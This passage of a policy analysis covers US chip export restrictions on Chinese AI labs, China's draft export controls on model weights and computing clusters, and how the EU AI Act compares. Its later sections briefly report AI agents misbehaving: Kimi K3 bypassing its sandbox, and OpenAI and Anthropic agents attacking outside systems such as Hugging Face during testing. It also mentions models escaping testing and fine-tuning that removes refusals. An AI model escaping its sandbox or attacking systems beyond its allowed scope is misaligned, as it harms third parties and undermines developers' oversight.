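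Companies that only build AI into their products have noticed the US restrictions much less. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few such companies train their own models and that those that do don't need the most powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). These companies could still be affected later if the laboratories that supply them release new models less often.

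China's Ministry of Commerce publicly protested the rule, calling it an abuse of export controls, according to the Wall Street Journal report. China does not appear to have taken any countermeasure aimed specifically at the rule by early December. Its own proposal to control exports of model weights dates from October, so it can't have been a reply.

### What Beijing gains and loses

The rule pushes Chinese developers towards computing power that Beijing can influence. A laboratory that moves its training from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia depends on a data centre that needed official approval and that Chinese inspectors can enter. It also depends on chips that officials can favour or hold back at the border.

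Fewer companies may also end up controlling computing power. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best in the competition for domestic capacity because they invested in it early. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. Officials could then slow or help a start-up by talking to a handful of cloud companies.

But the rule adds nothing to the computing capacity that Beijing can already direct. If overseas centres supply 30 per cent of the total and Chinese firms lost all of it, they would be left with the 70 per cent that the state could direct before. At its planned 2026 production rate, Huawei would need more than two and a half years to make chips with the same combined peak speed as one million H100s.

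Scarcity makes each decision about chips matter more. When a laboratory has no alternative abroad, an official who withholds approval for 10,000 chips can delay its next model by months. But the official also has a stronger reason to approve them, because the government wants Chinese models to keep up with American ones. Strict conditions on computing power would now harm China more than they did when laboratories could train abroad.

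Slower releases could help regulators in one respect. If Moonshot's release cycle did lengthen to more than a year, the CAC and the standards committees would have more time to adapt their tests between model generations.

Some training may become harder for the US and Chinese governments to see. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were exploring data centres in the US and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. They also said several large clusters inside China contain smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A company that hides a cluster from American investigators is unlikely to disclose it in Chinese paperwork, although Chinese officials may know about some clusters and tolerate them.

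### Lasting setback or faster substitution

Analysts largely agree that the rule will hurt Chinese labs in 2027. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects it to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Ho thinks that new model releases will slow significantly and that the effect will worsen over the coming months. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule amounted to a short-term "total lockdown" when combined with American companies' efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

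They differ more over what will happen next. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects the pressure to speed up the adoption of Chinese chips and predicts that the shift will become "irreversible" once domestic hardware and software work well together. Chen, though pessimistic about the near future, also calls the restrictions "a huge boost" to companies' determination to switch. Companies' actions and plans lend their view some support. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on chips they design themselves. Wu has said that Alibaba is already training the next generation of Qwen on in-house chips.

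Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a US congressional commission on China, doubts that American policy determines the outcome. He told the Wall Street Journal that China's leaders had already decided to build or steal the technology. If he is right, the rule affects companies that still preferred Nvidia more than it affects Chinese government policy.

The argument for a longer setback is that China has limited capacity to manufacture chips. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, was already running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to Ho, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Money that Tencent moves from Nvidia to Enflame may therefore mainly make these waits longer. The same American rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Reuters reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders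 and steered them towards much older processes.

The evidence for a setback through 2027 is stronger than the evidence for either longer-term forecast. Chinese companies now have the motive and the money to replace Nvidia, but domestic factories can't yet make enough advanced chips, and American lawmakers are considering tighter controls on the equipment those factories need.

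## Export controls on advanced models and computing clusters

The American rule of November 2026 limits the computing power that Chinese laboratories can use abroad. A month earlier, on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add the core technology of the largest AI models, including their weights, to China's list of controlled exports. Most of the announcement is still a draft, but a duty to register exports took effect the day it was issued.

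### What is in force and what is still a draft

The draft would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM has adjusted repeatedly since 2001. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. On 17 November the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies that the catalogue was still a draft and that they should not treat its bans and licences as law. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The previous revision, which added battery technologies, took about six months from a draft in January 2025 to the final text in July. At that pace this one would be ready in spring 2027.

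Export registration fills the gap until then. Before a company exports any of the 40 technologies, it must register on a MOFCOM platform. This also applies to exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October. Registration is necessary in four cases:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad, for example by authorising a foreign customer to use a model's weights.
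- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM specifies a further case.

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the deal's expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026) adds that the company must give the technology's secrecy grade on the form and explain any export made without a contract. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

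MOFCOM said in its official Q&A that the purposes of registration, which is not a licence, are to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and concludes that the ministry is collecting data to decide what to license.

The proposed bans don't bind anyone yet, so under the interim system a company could in principle register the export of a technology that the ministries intend to prohibit. Laws on state secrets or data might still stop the export, and few companies would want to tell the government about such a plan.

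### Prohibited and licensed technologies

The AI part of the draft has six prohibited and 17 restricted items. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, companies may never export prohibited technology. For restricted technology, the existing regulations on technology trade require the exporter to get official consent before it negotiates seriously with a foreign partner, and then a licence for the signed contract.

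The table groups the AI items by subject, following the English summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as services after training on important data; core technology of models that meet one of three tests |
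| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decision-making above set thresholds |
| Cyberattack and defence | Generation and disguise of malicious code that can attack those same systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws above set benchmarks |
| Deepfakes and hidden data | Verification systems for risks from cross-border transfers of Chinese network data | Detectors with at least 98% accuracy; advanced methods of hiding data in images and video |
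| Speech and language | None | Voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
| Chips | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Methods of connecting and managing more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards |

The category can depend on both the intended use and what the technology can do. An agent built for office work might or might not need a licence, while a similar agent built for military systems would fall under the ban. AI that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the ministries propose requiring a licence for it.

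MOFCOM calls the list "precise and limited", expects most AI technology to remain free to export, and excludes products made with the listed technologies. Akin, however, considers the scope of both the controlled technologies and the registration duty unsettled.

### Three tests for size and capability, and one for training data

For large models, the controlled "core technology" goes well beyond the finished weights. It includes key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for improving training or speeding up inference. An exporter would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

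1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that first appeared in American rules.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capability is at a "global leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平), which means a place in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Press accounts disagree on whether the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on important data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says they do. On that reading, a model with 3 trillion parameters would not be covered if its developer had used no such data. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, treats size and ranking as sufficient on their own.

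The second account is correct. The draft has one item for models trained on important data and another for the core technology of models that meet a size, compute or capability test. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the exceptions for training data apply only to the first item. A very large model can therefore need a licence even if all its training data came from the public web, and a small model can need one because of its data alone.

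The training-data item has two exceptions. The first covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain. The second applies if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and three other conditions are met: the developer took suitable security measures, the data did not substantially improve core research capability in its field, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. For a model trained on 35 trillion tokens, the limit would be 35 billion tokens of important data.

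The proposed ban would apply to models trained on core data, the most sensitive legal category. The same firm points out that these items cover the model even when the original data never leaves China. For example, a developer that trained a small medical model on restricted hospital records couldn't avoid the control by sending only the weights to a foreign customer.

The ranking test is the vaguest of the four. According to the text ChinaTalk quotes, the draft relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but doesn't name any. The ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised ability, global usage, safety, training efficiency or "others". Testing organisations often rank the leading models differently, so a developer could be ninth on one list and fifteenth on another.

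Some of these criteria also have strange effects. A cheap model of middling ability could need a licence because many developers use it. A model could also need one because it ranked among the world's ten safest, though a high safety score is a poor reason to restrict it if the aim is to prevent harm. Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a model might need a licence when the parties sign a contract but not when the developer delivers the weights, or the reverse.

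The ranking test has one advantage over the other two, which is that it adjusts as the technology advances. A fixed number of parameters or FLOP goes out of date unless officials revise it. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue but has given no timetable for reviewing the thresholds.

### A worked case: a model with 2.4 trillion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion total parameters, of which about 95 billion are active for each token. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens. This figure is an assumption, but it is a realistic one. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The usual approximation gives:

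6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model's parameter count is 20 per cent above the size threshold, so its unpublished core technology would need a licence.

The compute result doesn't depend much on the assumption. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Alibaba would have had to use about 175 trillion tokens in the main training run, or four times as much computing in later reinforcement learning as in that run.

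A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, can produce the opposite result. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 42 trillion tokens, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP with only a fifth of the parameters needed for the size test. Few Chinese laboratories are likely to build one, because a mixture-of-experts model gives better results for the same scarce computing power.

The size test therefore matters more at present. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October. Four released Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none that large.

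A laboratory could avoid the size test by keeping its model to 1.9 trillion parameters, with little loss of performance. A strong model of that size might still rank in the top ten, so this would work best for models just behind the leading group. Staying under the threshold may become less attractive as models grow. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

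### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's Q&A distinguishes between the ways Chinese companies serve foreign customers according to whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a model on a foreign customer's own servers moves such technology, but running the model on a server in Hangzhou to answer the customer's questions does not.

The table applies the draft and the interim registration duty to a model that meets one of the three tests and has unpublished weights.

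| What the developer does | Once the draft becomes final | Registration since 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a copy on a foreign bank's servers | Licence | Required |
| Runs the model on its own servers in Singapore | Automatic licence may be available | Probably required if a foreign subsidiary gets the right to use it |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence may be available | Apparently required |
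| Serves foreign users through an API, website or app | Outside the model controls | Not among the listed cases |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones sold abroad | Outside the model controls | Unclear |
| Sells itself to a foreign buyer | Licence probably needed | Required |

Officials routinely grant automatic licences, and MOFCOM expects exports to leave almost as soon as companies report them. It gave the developer's own cloud abroad as an example of a deployment with "relatively controllable" risk. A rented foreign server doesn't clearly fit that description, so a developer that uses one might have to apply for an ordinary licence.

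This matters for companies that sell through American cloud providers, such as Z.ai, which offers models on Amazon Web Services. If Z.ai put a covered model there without first publishing the weights, the copy would be on a foreign company's machines. Z.ai could serve the same customers without a licence through an API hosted in China, but customers who want to keep their data in their own country may not accept that.

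Because the export rules exclude APIs, they don't prevent distillation, which American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of using against them. A foreign competitor could use distillation to obtain some of a Chinese model's ability without receiving any controlled weights or code. The developer can limit this by watching for unusual use, but the rules don't require it to.

MOFCOM's exclusion for API access also refers only to restricted models, so it's unclear whether a developer could give foreign customers access to a system that falls under one of the proposed bans. This gap may matter more than the 2 trillion threshold for a model that can write and disguise malicious code.

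### Open weights

The draft treats weights that are already public differently from weights that a company is about to publish. Technology that has entered the public domain through an open release or an academic paper is outside the controls, and according to Akin this applies to all 23 AI items. Anyone abroad can therefore keep using, copying and changing weights that a Chinese laboratory has already published, even if the model exceeds every threshold.

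If a new model meets a test, publishing its weights is an export, for which the draft proposes an automatic licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says this would let the export proceed "upon registration". A laboratory that published the weights without registering would break the rule, but officials couldn't undo the release.

The exemption covers only what the laboratory has published. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies usually release weights without the training data or training code. The unreleased data and code may be more useful to a foreign competitor than the weights, because they would help it build the next model. A laboratory could freely discuss its published architecture with a foreign partner but still need a licence to share its training code.

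Akin notes that the government hasn't released all the details of these easier procedures, which will determine how much control the licence gives officials. If officials must approve every complete application, the licence would do little more than give them a record. If they can withdraw a release from the automatic route because a model is too capable, they could stop an open release before it happens, which the CAC's filing procedure doesn't clearly allow. The easier procedures also seem to apply only to restricted technology, so a laboratory couldn't count on them for a model that fell under a ban.

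Under the draft, weights released before the final catalogue takes effect would already be in the public domain and would never need a licence. A laboratory with a large model nearly ready might therefore rush its release and leave less time for safety testing, although the interim duty to register would still apply.

### Clusters and chip designs

The cluster items control know-how for connecting more than 10,000 accelerator cards, keeping a training run going when some cards fail, scheduling communication between cards, and dividing work among chips of different types. Each item has further technical thresholds. Chinese companies have had to become good at these methods because they combine weaker chips from several makers.

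Renting time on a cluster in Zhengzhou to a foreign customer doesn't make the cluster an export, as long as the customer doesn't receive the management software. But if a Chinese company built a 10,000-card data centre for a Gulf state and handed over that software, it would probably need a licence. Chinese companies could get automatic licences for data centres they build and operate themselves abroad.

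The chip restrictions cover some designs that stack or closely connect several pieces of silicon, along with designs for three-dimensional flash memory, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. A Chinese designer that uses a foreign factory has to send it the design, which would be an export. MOFCOM proposes automatic licences for these exports too. Without these licences, the catalogue would have made it harder for Chinese designers to get their chips made when American rules were already cutting off some of their orders.

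MOFCOM also promises easier exports for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. Members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with technology exports for training and cooperation. This gives the government something to offer countries that join the organization, which it helped to found.

### Foreign takeovers after Manus

Manus, the agent company, was founded in China and had moved its base to Singapore by December 2025, when the American company Meta agreed to buy it. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and then a national security review led by the NDRC forced the parties to reverse it. That review examined foreign investment, and the government had to decide whether it could apply to a company that had formally left China.

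Announcement 48 covers the same kind of deal by regulating the technology involved. Its third registration case applies when the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity. ChinaTalk interprets this as writing the Manus decision into the rules. It expects that similar deals will need an export licence and that moving a company's headquarters will no longer take it out of China's reach.

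That interpretation is plausible but goes further than the present rule. For now, the parties only have to register, and only if the company holds a listed technology. A start-up whose agent falls below the thresholds would not be covered. The rule also refers to technology in China, so a company that had moved its code and staff to Singapore years earlier could argue that it no longer held any there. If a company moves now, transferring its technology to the Singapore entity could itself require registration, so officials would learn about the transfer before a foreign buyer appeared.

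"Actual control" is another uncertain term. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists it among the open questions, along with minority investments. For example, a foreign fund might own 20 per cent of a laboratory and have the right to veto its budget or choose its chief executive. Many start-ups raise money on such terms, so they need to know before signing which rights amount to control.

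### Early effects on model releases

DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, as reproduced in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. No independent confirmation has appeared, and a state outlet had an incentive to choose two cases that went smoothly. If the account is accurate, registration can take less than a week, and companies treat an open release as an export to be registered.

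The reason these two companies had to register is less clear. Neither had one of the four models above 2 trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached the compute threshold. They may have relied on the top-ten test, held another listed technology or registered as a precaution. Because the tests are vague and the government is asking for information, registering is the safer choice for any large laboratory. The number of registrations may therefore be a poor guide to how many models the draft covers.

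Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of new models by November, and press reports linked this to the proposed ban. The draft gives them a motive, because a model that could generate and disguise malicious code above the thresholds might count as prohibited technology, and its developer could not then get an automatic licence to publish its weights. Weakening those functions makes a model more likely to stay in the restricted category or outside the catalogue.

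Other causes are likely. Kimi K3 had bypassed its sandbox in Britain in August, which embarrassed Moonshot and gave it a reason to be careful with its next model. Both companies want foreign customers, who may be wary of a model known for hacking. The draft probably affected the timing and extent of the cuts, but there is no public evidence of how either company reached its decision. A company that releases a weaker version may also still have the stronger one.

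Alibaba keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed, but this is even weaker evidence that the draft has had an effect. The company withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, more than a year before the draft, and closed models bring customers to its cloud business. The draft also gives Alibaba no strong reason to withhold weights, since open releases would get easy treatment under it.

Comparing releases before and after 16 October would not settle the question, because companies knew about the plan in advance. In July, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had called in Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* summarises the report. The talks covered closed models, some open-weight models and models not yet released. Officials also considered making it an offence under national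 security law to leak or steal core AI technology.

The draft is milder than those discussions suggested. It does not restrict API access, and it gives open releases an easier route. MOFCOM says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, so their objections may explain the difference. A laboratory that grew more cautious in August or September could have been reacting to stricter ideas that the ministry later dropped.

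### A safety measure or protection for industry?

MOFCOM presents the AI controls mainly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the technology could threaten security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The stated aim is to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The proposed bans on attack technology fit this explanation well.

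Much of the rest fits it badly. Software for managing a large cluster and designs for flash memory aren't dangerous in the way malicious code is. A world ranking in training efficiency measures commercial value at least as well as risk. None of the three tests for large models checks whether a model can help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The same announcement covers solar cells, which MOFCOM says have uses in space and defence.

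Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times said such updates were meant to protect national security and prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which China has a growing edge. The catalogue's history supports his view. The government added recommendation algorithms in 2020, when the US government was pressing for a sale of TikTok. It added battery technologies in 2025, a move CSET interpreted as a sign of confidence in China's lead.

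The government may see no conflict between protecting safety and protecting industry. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. Officials who think this way would see little sense in asking which of the two a control protects. The distinction still matters to outsiders, because a control designed to protect valuable technology won't necessarily reduce the most serious risks.

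The promise of quick approval for open weights is hard to reconcile with a main aim of either preventing misuse or protecting valuable technology, since anyone can download the weights. The most likely explanation is that officials want to keep the foreign users that open models have won for China, while gaining advance notice of major releases and a possible way to stop one.

MOFCOM's decisions on individual models would be better evidence of its motives than its statements. If it approved the open release of a model with strong hacking abilities but refused to let a laboratory share efficient training methods, industrial protection would be the better explanation. The opposite decisions would make its safety argument more convincing.

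## Comparison with the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of comprehensive AI statute that China keeps postponing. It covers both general-purpose models and the products built on them, but a developer doesn't need permission to release a frontier model in the EU. The developer must test and document its own model, and the European Commission can later check that work and impose fines far higher than those in China's Cybersecurity Law.

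### Releasing a model

The lightest duties apply to nearly every general-purpose model. The European Commission puts a model in this category if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and hand it to regulators on request;
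- give companies that want to build the model into their products enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

In China, the CAC sees a model's test questions and data rules before release, while the public learns little more than the model's name and filing number. In the EU, the public gets a summary of the training content, and regulators may never ask for the rest of the documentation.

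Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term that includes the risk of losing control of the model. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities that qualify it for this category once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model before release, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold.

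A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks and theft.

DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model, estimated earlier at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is at twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the one in China's draft export controls. If Alibaba offers the model in the EU, it has to assess dangers that China's filing tests leave out. Publishing the weights would not remove this obligation, because the exception for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk.

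A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it before its publication in July 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way, much as Chinese companies do when they ignore a recommended standard.

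### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, the powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, more than 200 times the top fine under the Cybersecurity Law.

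The Commission can also demand access to a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the steps that lead to a fine. The law firm CMS noted that the draft allowed the Commission to require source code, weights and access to the hosting infrastructure. With that access, evaluators could test what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

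So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It confirmed on 1 September that it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned safety, and others copyright and transparency. The Spanish site says misleading answers could bring the maximum fine.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks on outside systems during testing, including one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Commission can ask by simple request or by formal decision, and that it hadn't disclosed which it had used. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen,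 the responsible commissioner, said companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were possible. The Commission does not appear to have found any model provider in breach by early December.

The AI Act may not cover those incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Many lawyers disagree, and a company facing a fine on this ground would have good reason to go to court. The official's answer also casts doubt on the report in *The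 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can routinely evaluate models before release.

China's filing rules have the same gap as the AI Act, since they exempt models that the public can't use. The European Commission is trying to narrow the AI Act's gap through its interpretation of the law. If the courts accept that interpretation, a developer could be liable under the AI Act when a model escapes during testing. China's Interim Measures on generative AI don't provide for such liability.

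### Building a model into a product

EU law separates the model from the "AI system" that contains it. The developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that integrates it takes on those for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But if the developer clearly bars others from distributing or using the model in the EU, a company that brings it there anyway takes on the model duties too. Tencent's licences for some Hunyuan models have excluded the EU, so a product maker has to check the licence before downloading a model.

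A company that changes a model's weights can also become a model provider, but the threshold is high. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the change uses more than that, the Commission assumes that it significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

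A company over the limit normally must document only its own modification. If the model has systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for that category, including notification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European companies modify existing models and that small changes shouldn't burden them unduly.

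The Commission's reasoning works well for a shop that teaches a model its returns policy, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Someone can use a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the EU limit, to train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. China's practice of requiring a new filing for a fine-tuned model would apply to that model if a company offered it to the public, but it also applies to the shop's model.

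The EU's heaviest duties for AI products depend on how a system is used. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as checking a person's creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. In a lift, for example, a model that controls the doors is a safety component because its failure could injure someone, but a model that answers passengers' questions isn't.

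The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. It also needs a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside the system, specifying the information and technical access the provider will receive. The exception for free, open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models. On this wording, a medical-device maker that downloads DeepSeek's weights for a high-risk product needs a contract with DeepSeek, which may have little interest in signing one.

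None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. A system already lawfully on sale by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly, which gives companies an incentive to launch early and change little. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

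### One customer-service app in both markets

Suppose a furniture retailer fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on 50 million tokens of customer conversations. It runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers and builds it into an app that anyone can use to ask about orders and returns.

The usual approximation, with V3's 37 billion active parameters, gives the computing for the fine-tuning:

6 × 37 billion × 50 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

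A third of V3's original training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The retailer would need almost 5 trillion tokens to reach that limit and become a model provider, roughly 100,000 times as many as it used. If it couldn't estimate V3's training compute, the limit would instead be a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 150 billion tokens, which is still 3,000 times as many as it used.

| Before launch | EU | China |
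|---|---|---|
| Permission | None | Most likely a full model filing |
| Safety tests | None specific to the AI Act for this use | Assessment against the filing standard; tests by the provincial CAC office |
| Customers' old conversations | A lawful basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Consent or another lawful basis; checks of the training data for prohibited content |
| Notice to users | They must know that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | A visible AI label, plus the model's name and filing number |
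| Hidden marking | A machine-readable mark on generated content | A metadata label in files |
| Staff | Measures to support their understanding of AI | No matching duty in the filing and labelling rules |
| App store | No check under the AI Act | Check of the labelling materials |

The EU duties on notices and marking have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus extended the deadline to 2 December only for marking by systems that were already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The retailer could meet these requirements in the weeks it takes to build the app, whereas in China it would probably have to wait months for the CAC.

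The retailer may get less help from DeepSeek in the EU than the act seems to require. V3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, so DeepSeek probably qualifies for the open-source exception and doesn't have to give information to product makers. DeepSeek would lose the exception if it charged for commercial use of the weights.

Small changes to the plan can reverse the comparison. If the retailer calls an unchanged model that the CAC has already cleared, it needs only a registration in China. If the app also decides which customers may pay in instalments, it is assessing their creditworthiness, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that this is a high-risk use under EU rules. From December 2027 the retailer would need the documentation, oversight and supplier contract described above. The Chinese filing tests would stay much the same, though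 financial regulators might add their own requirements.

### Cybersecurity in several laws

China's Cybersecurity Law gives basic security duties to every network operator. The EU spreads these duties over several laws. NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, banking and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products. The fines in the table are maximums, and where two figures appear, the higher one applies.

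| Subject | China's Cybersecurity Law | EU law | EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security and incidents | Articles 23 and 27, for every network operator | NIS2, for organisations in its sectors | National maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" organisations |
| Defects in products | Article 24 | Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Manipulation of high-risk AI | No specific article | AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
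| Protection of the most capable models | General duties only | AI Act, Article 55 | €15 million or 3% |
| Personal data | Articles 42 to 44 | GDPR | €20 million or 4% |

China's Cybersecurity Law leaves fewer gaps in coverage than the EU's rules. A small European laboratory that only develops models may fall outside NIS2, and one that only sells access to a model on its servers generally doesn't supply a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. Both would be network operators under the Chinese law. NIS2 also depends on national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

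EU law is more specific than Chinese law about attacks on AI. Article 15 of the AI Act lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, while the Chinese phrase "security defects" leaves more doubt about whether such weaknesses count. But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. To limit duplication, the Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the corresponding part of Article 15.

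Reporting deadlines are shorter in China, where an ordinary network operator has four hours to report a relatively serious incident. NIS2 allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 for a fuller notification. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the same two periods for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. It set start dates of September 2026 for that duty and December 2027 for most of its other requirements.

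### Public computing power

The EU offers computing power but does not control who may buy it elsewhere. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, European countries and private members, finances public supercomputers and "AI factories", which combine computing with technical help. It had selected 19 AI factories by October 2025. Researchers and companies apply for computing time, and start-ups and small companies can get it free for AI development.

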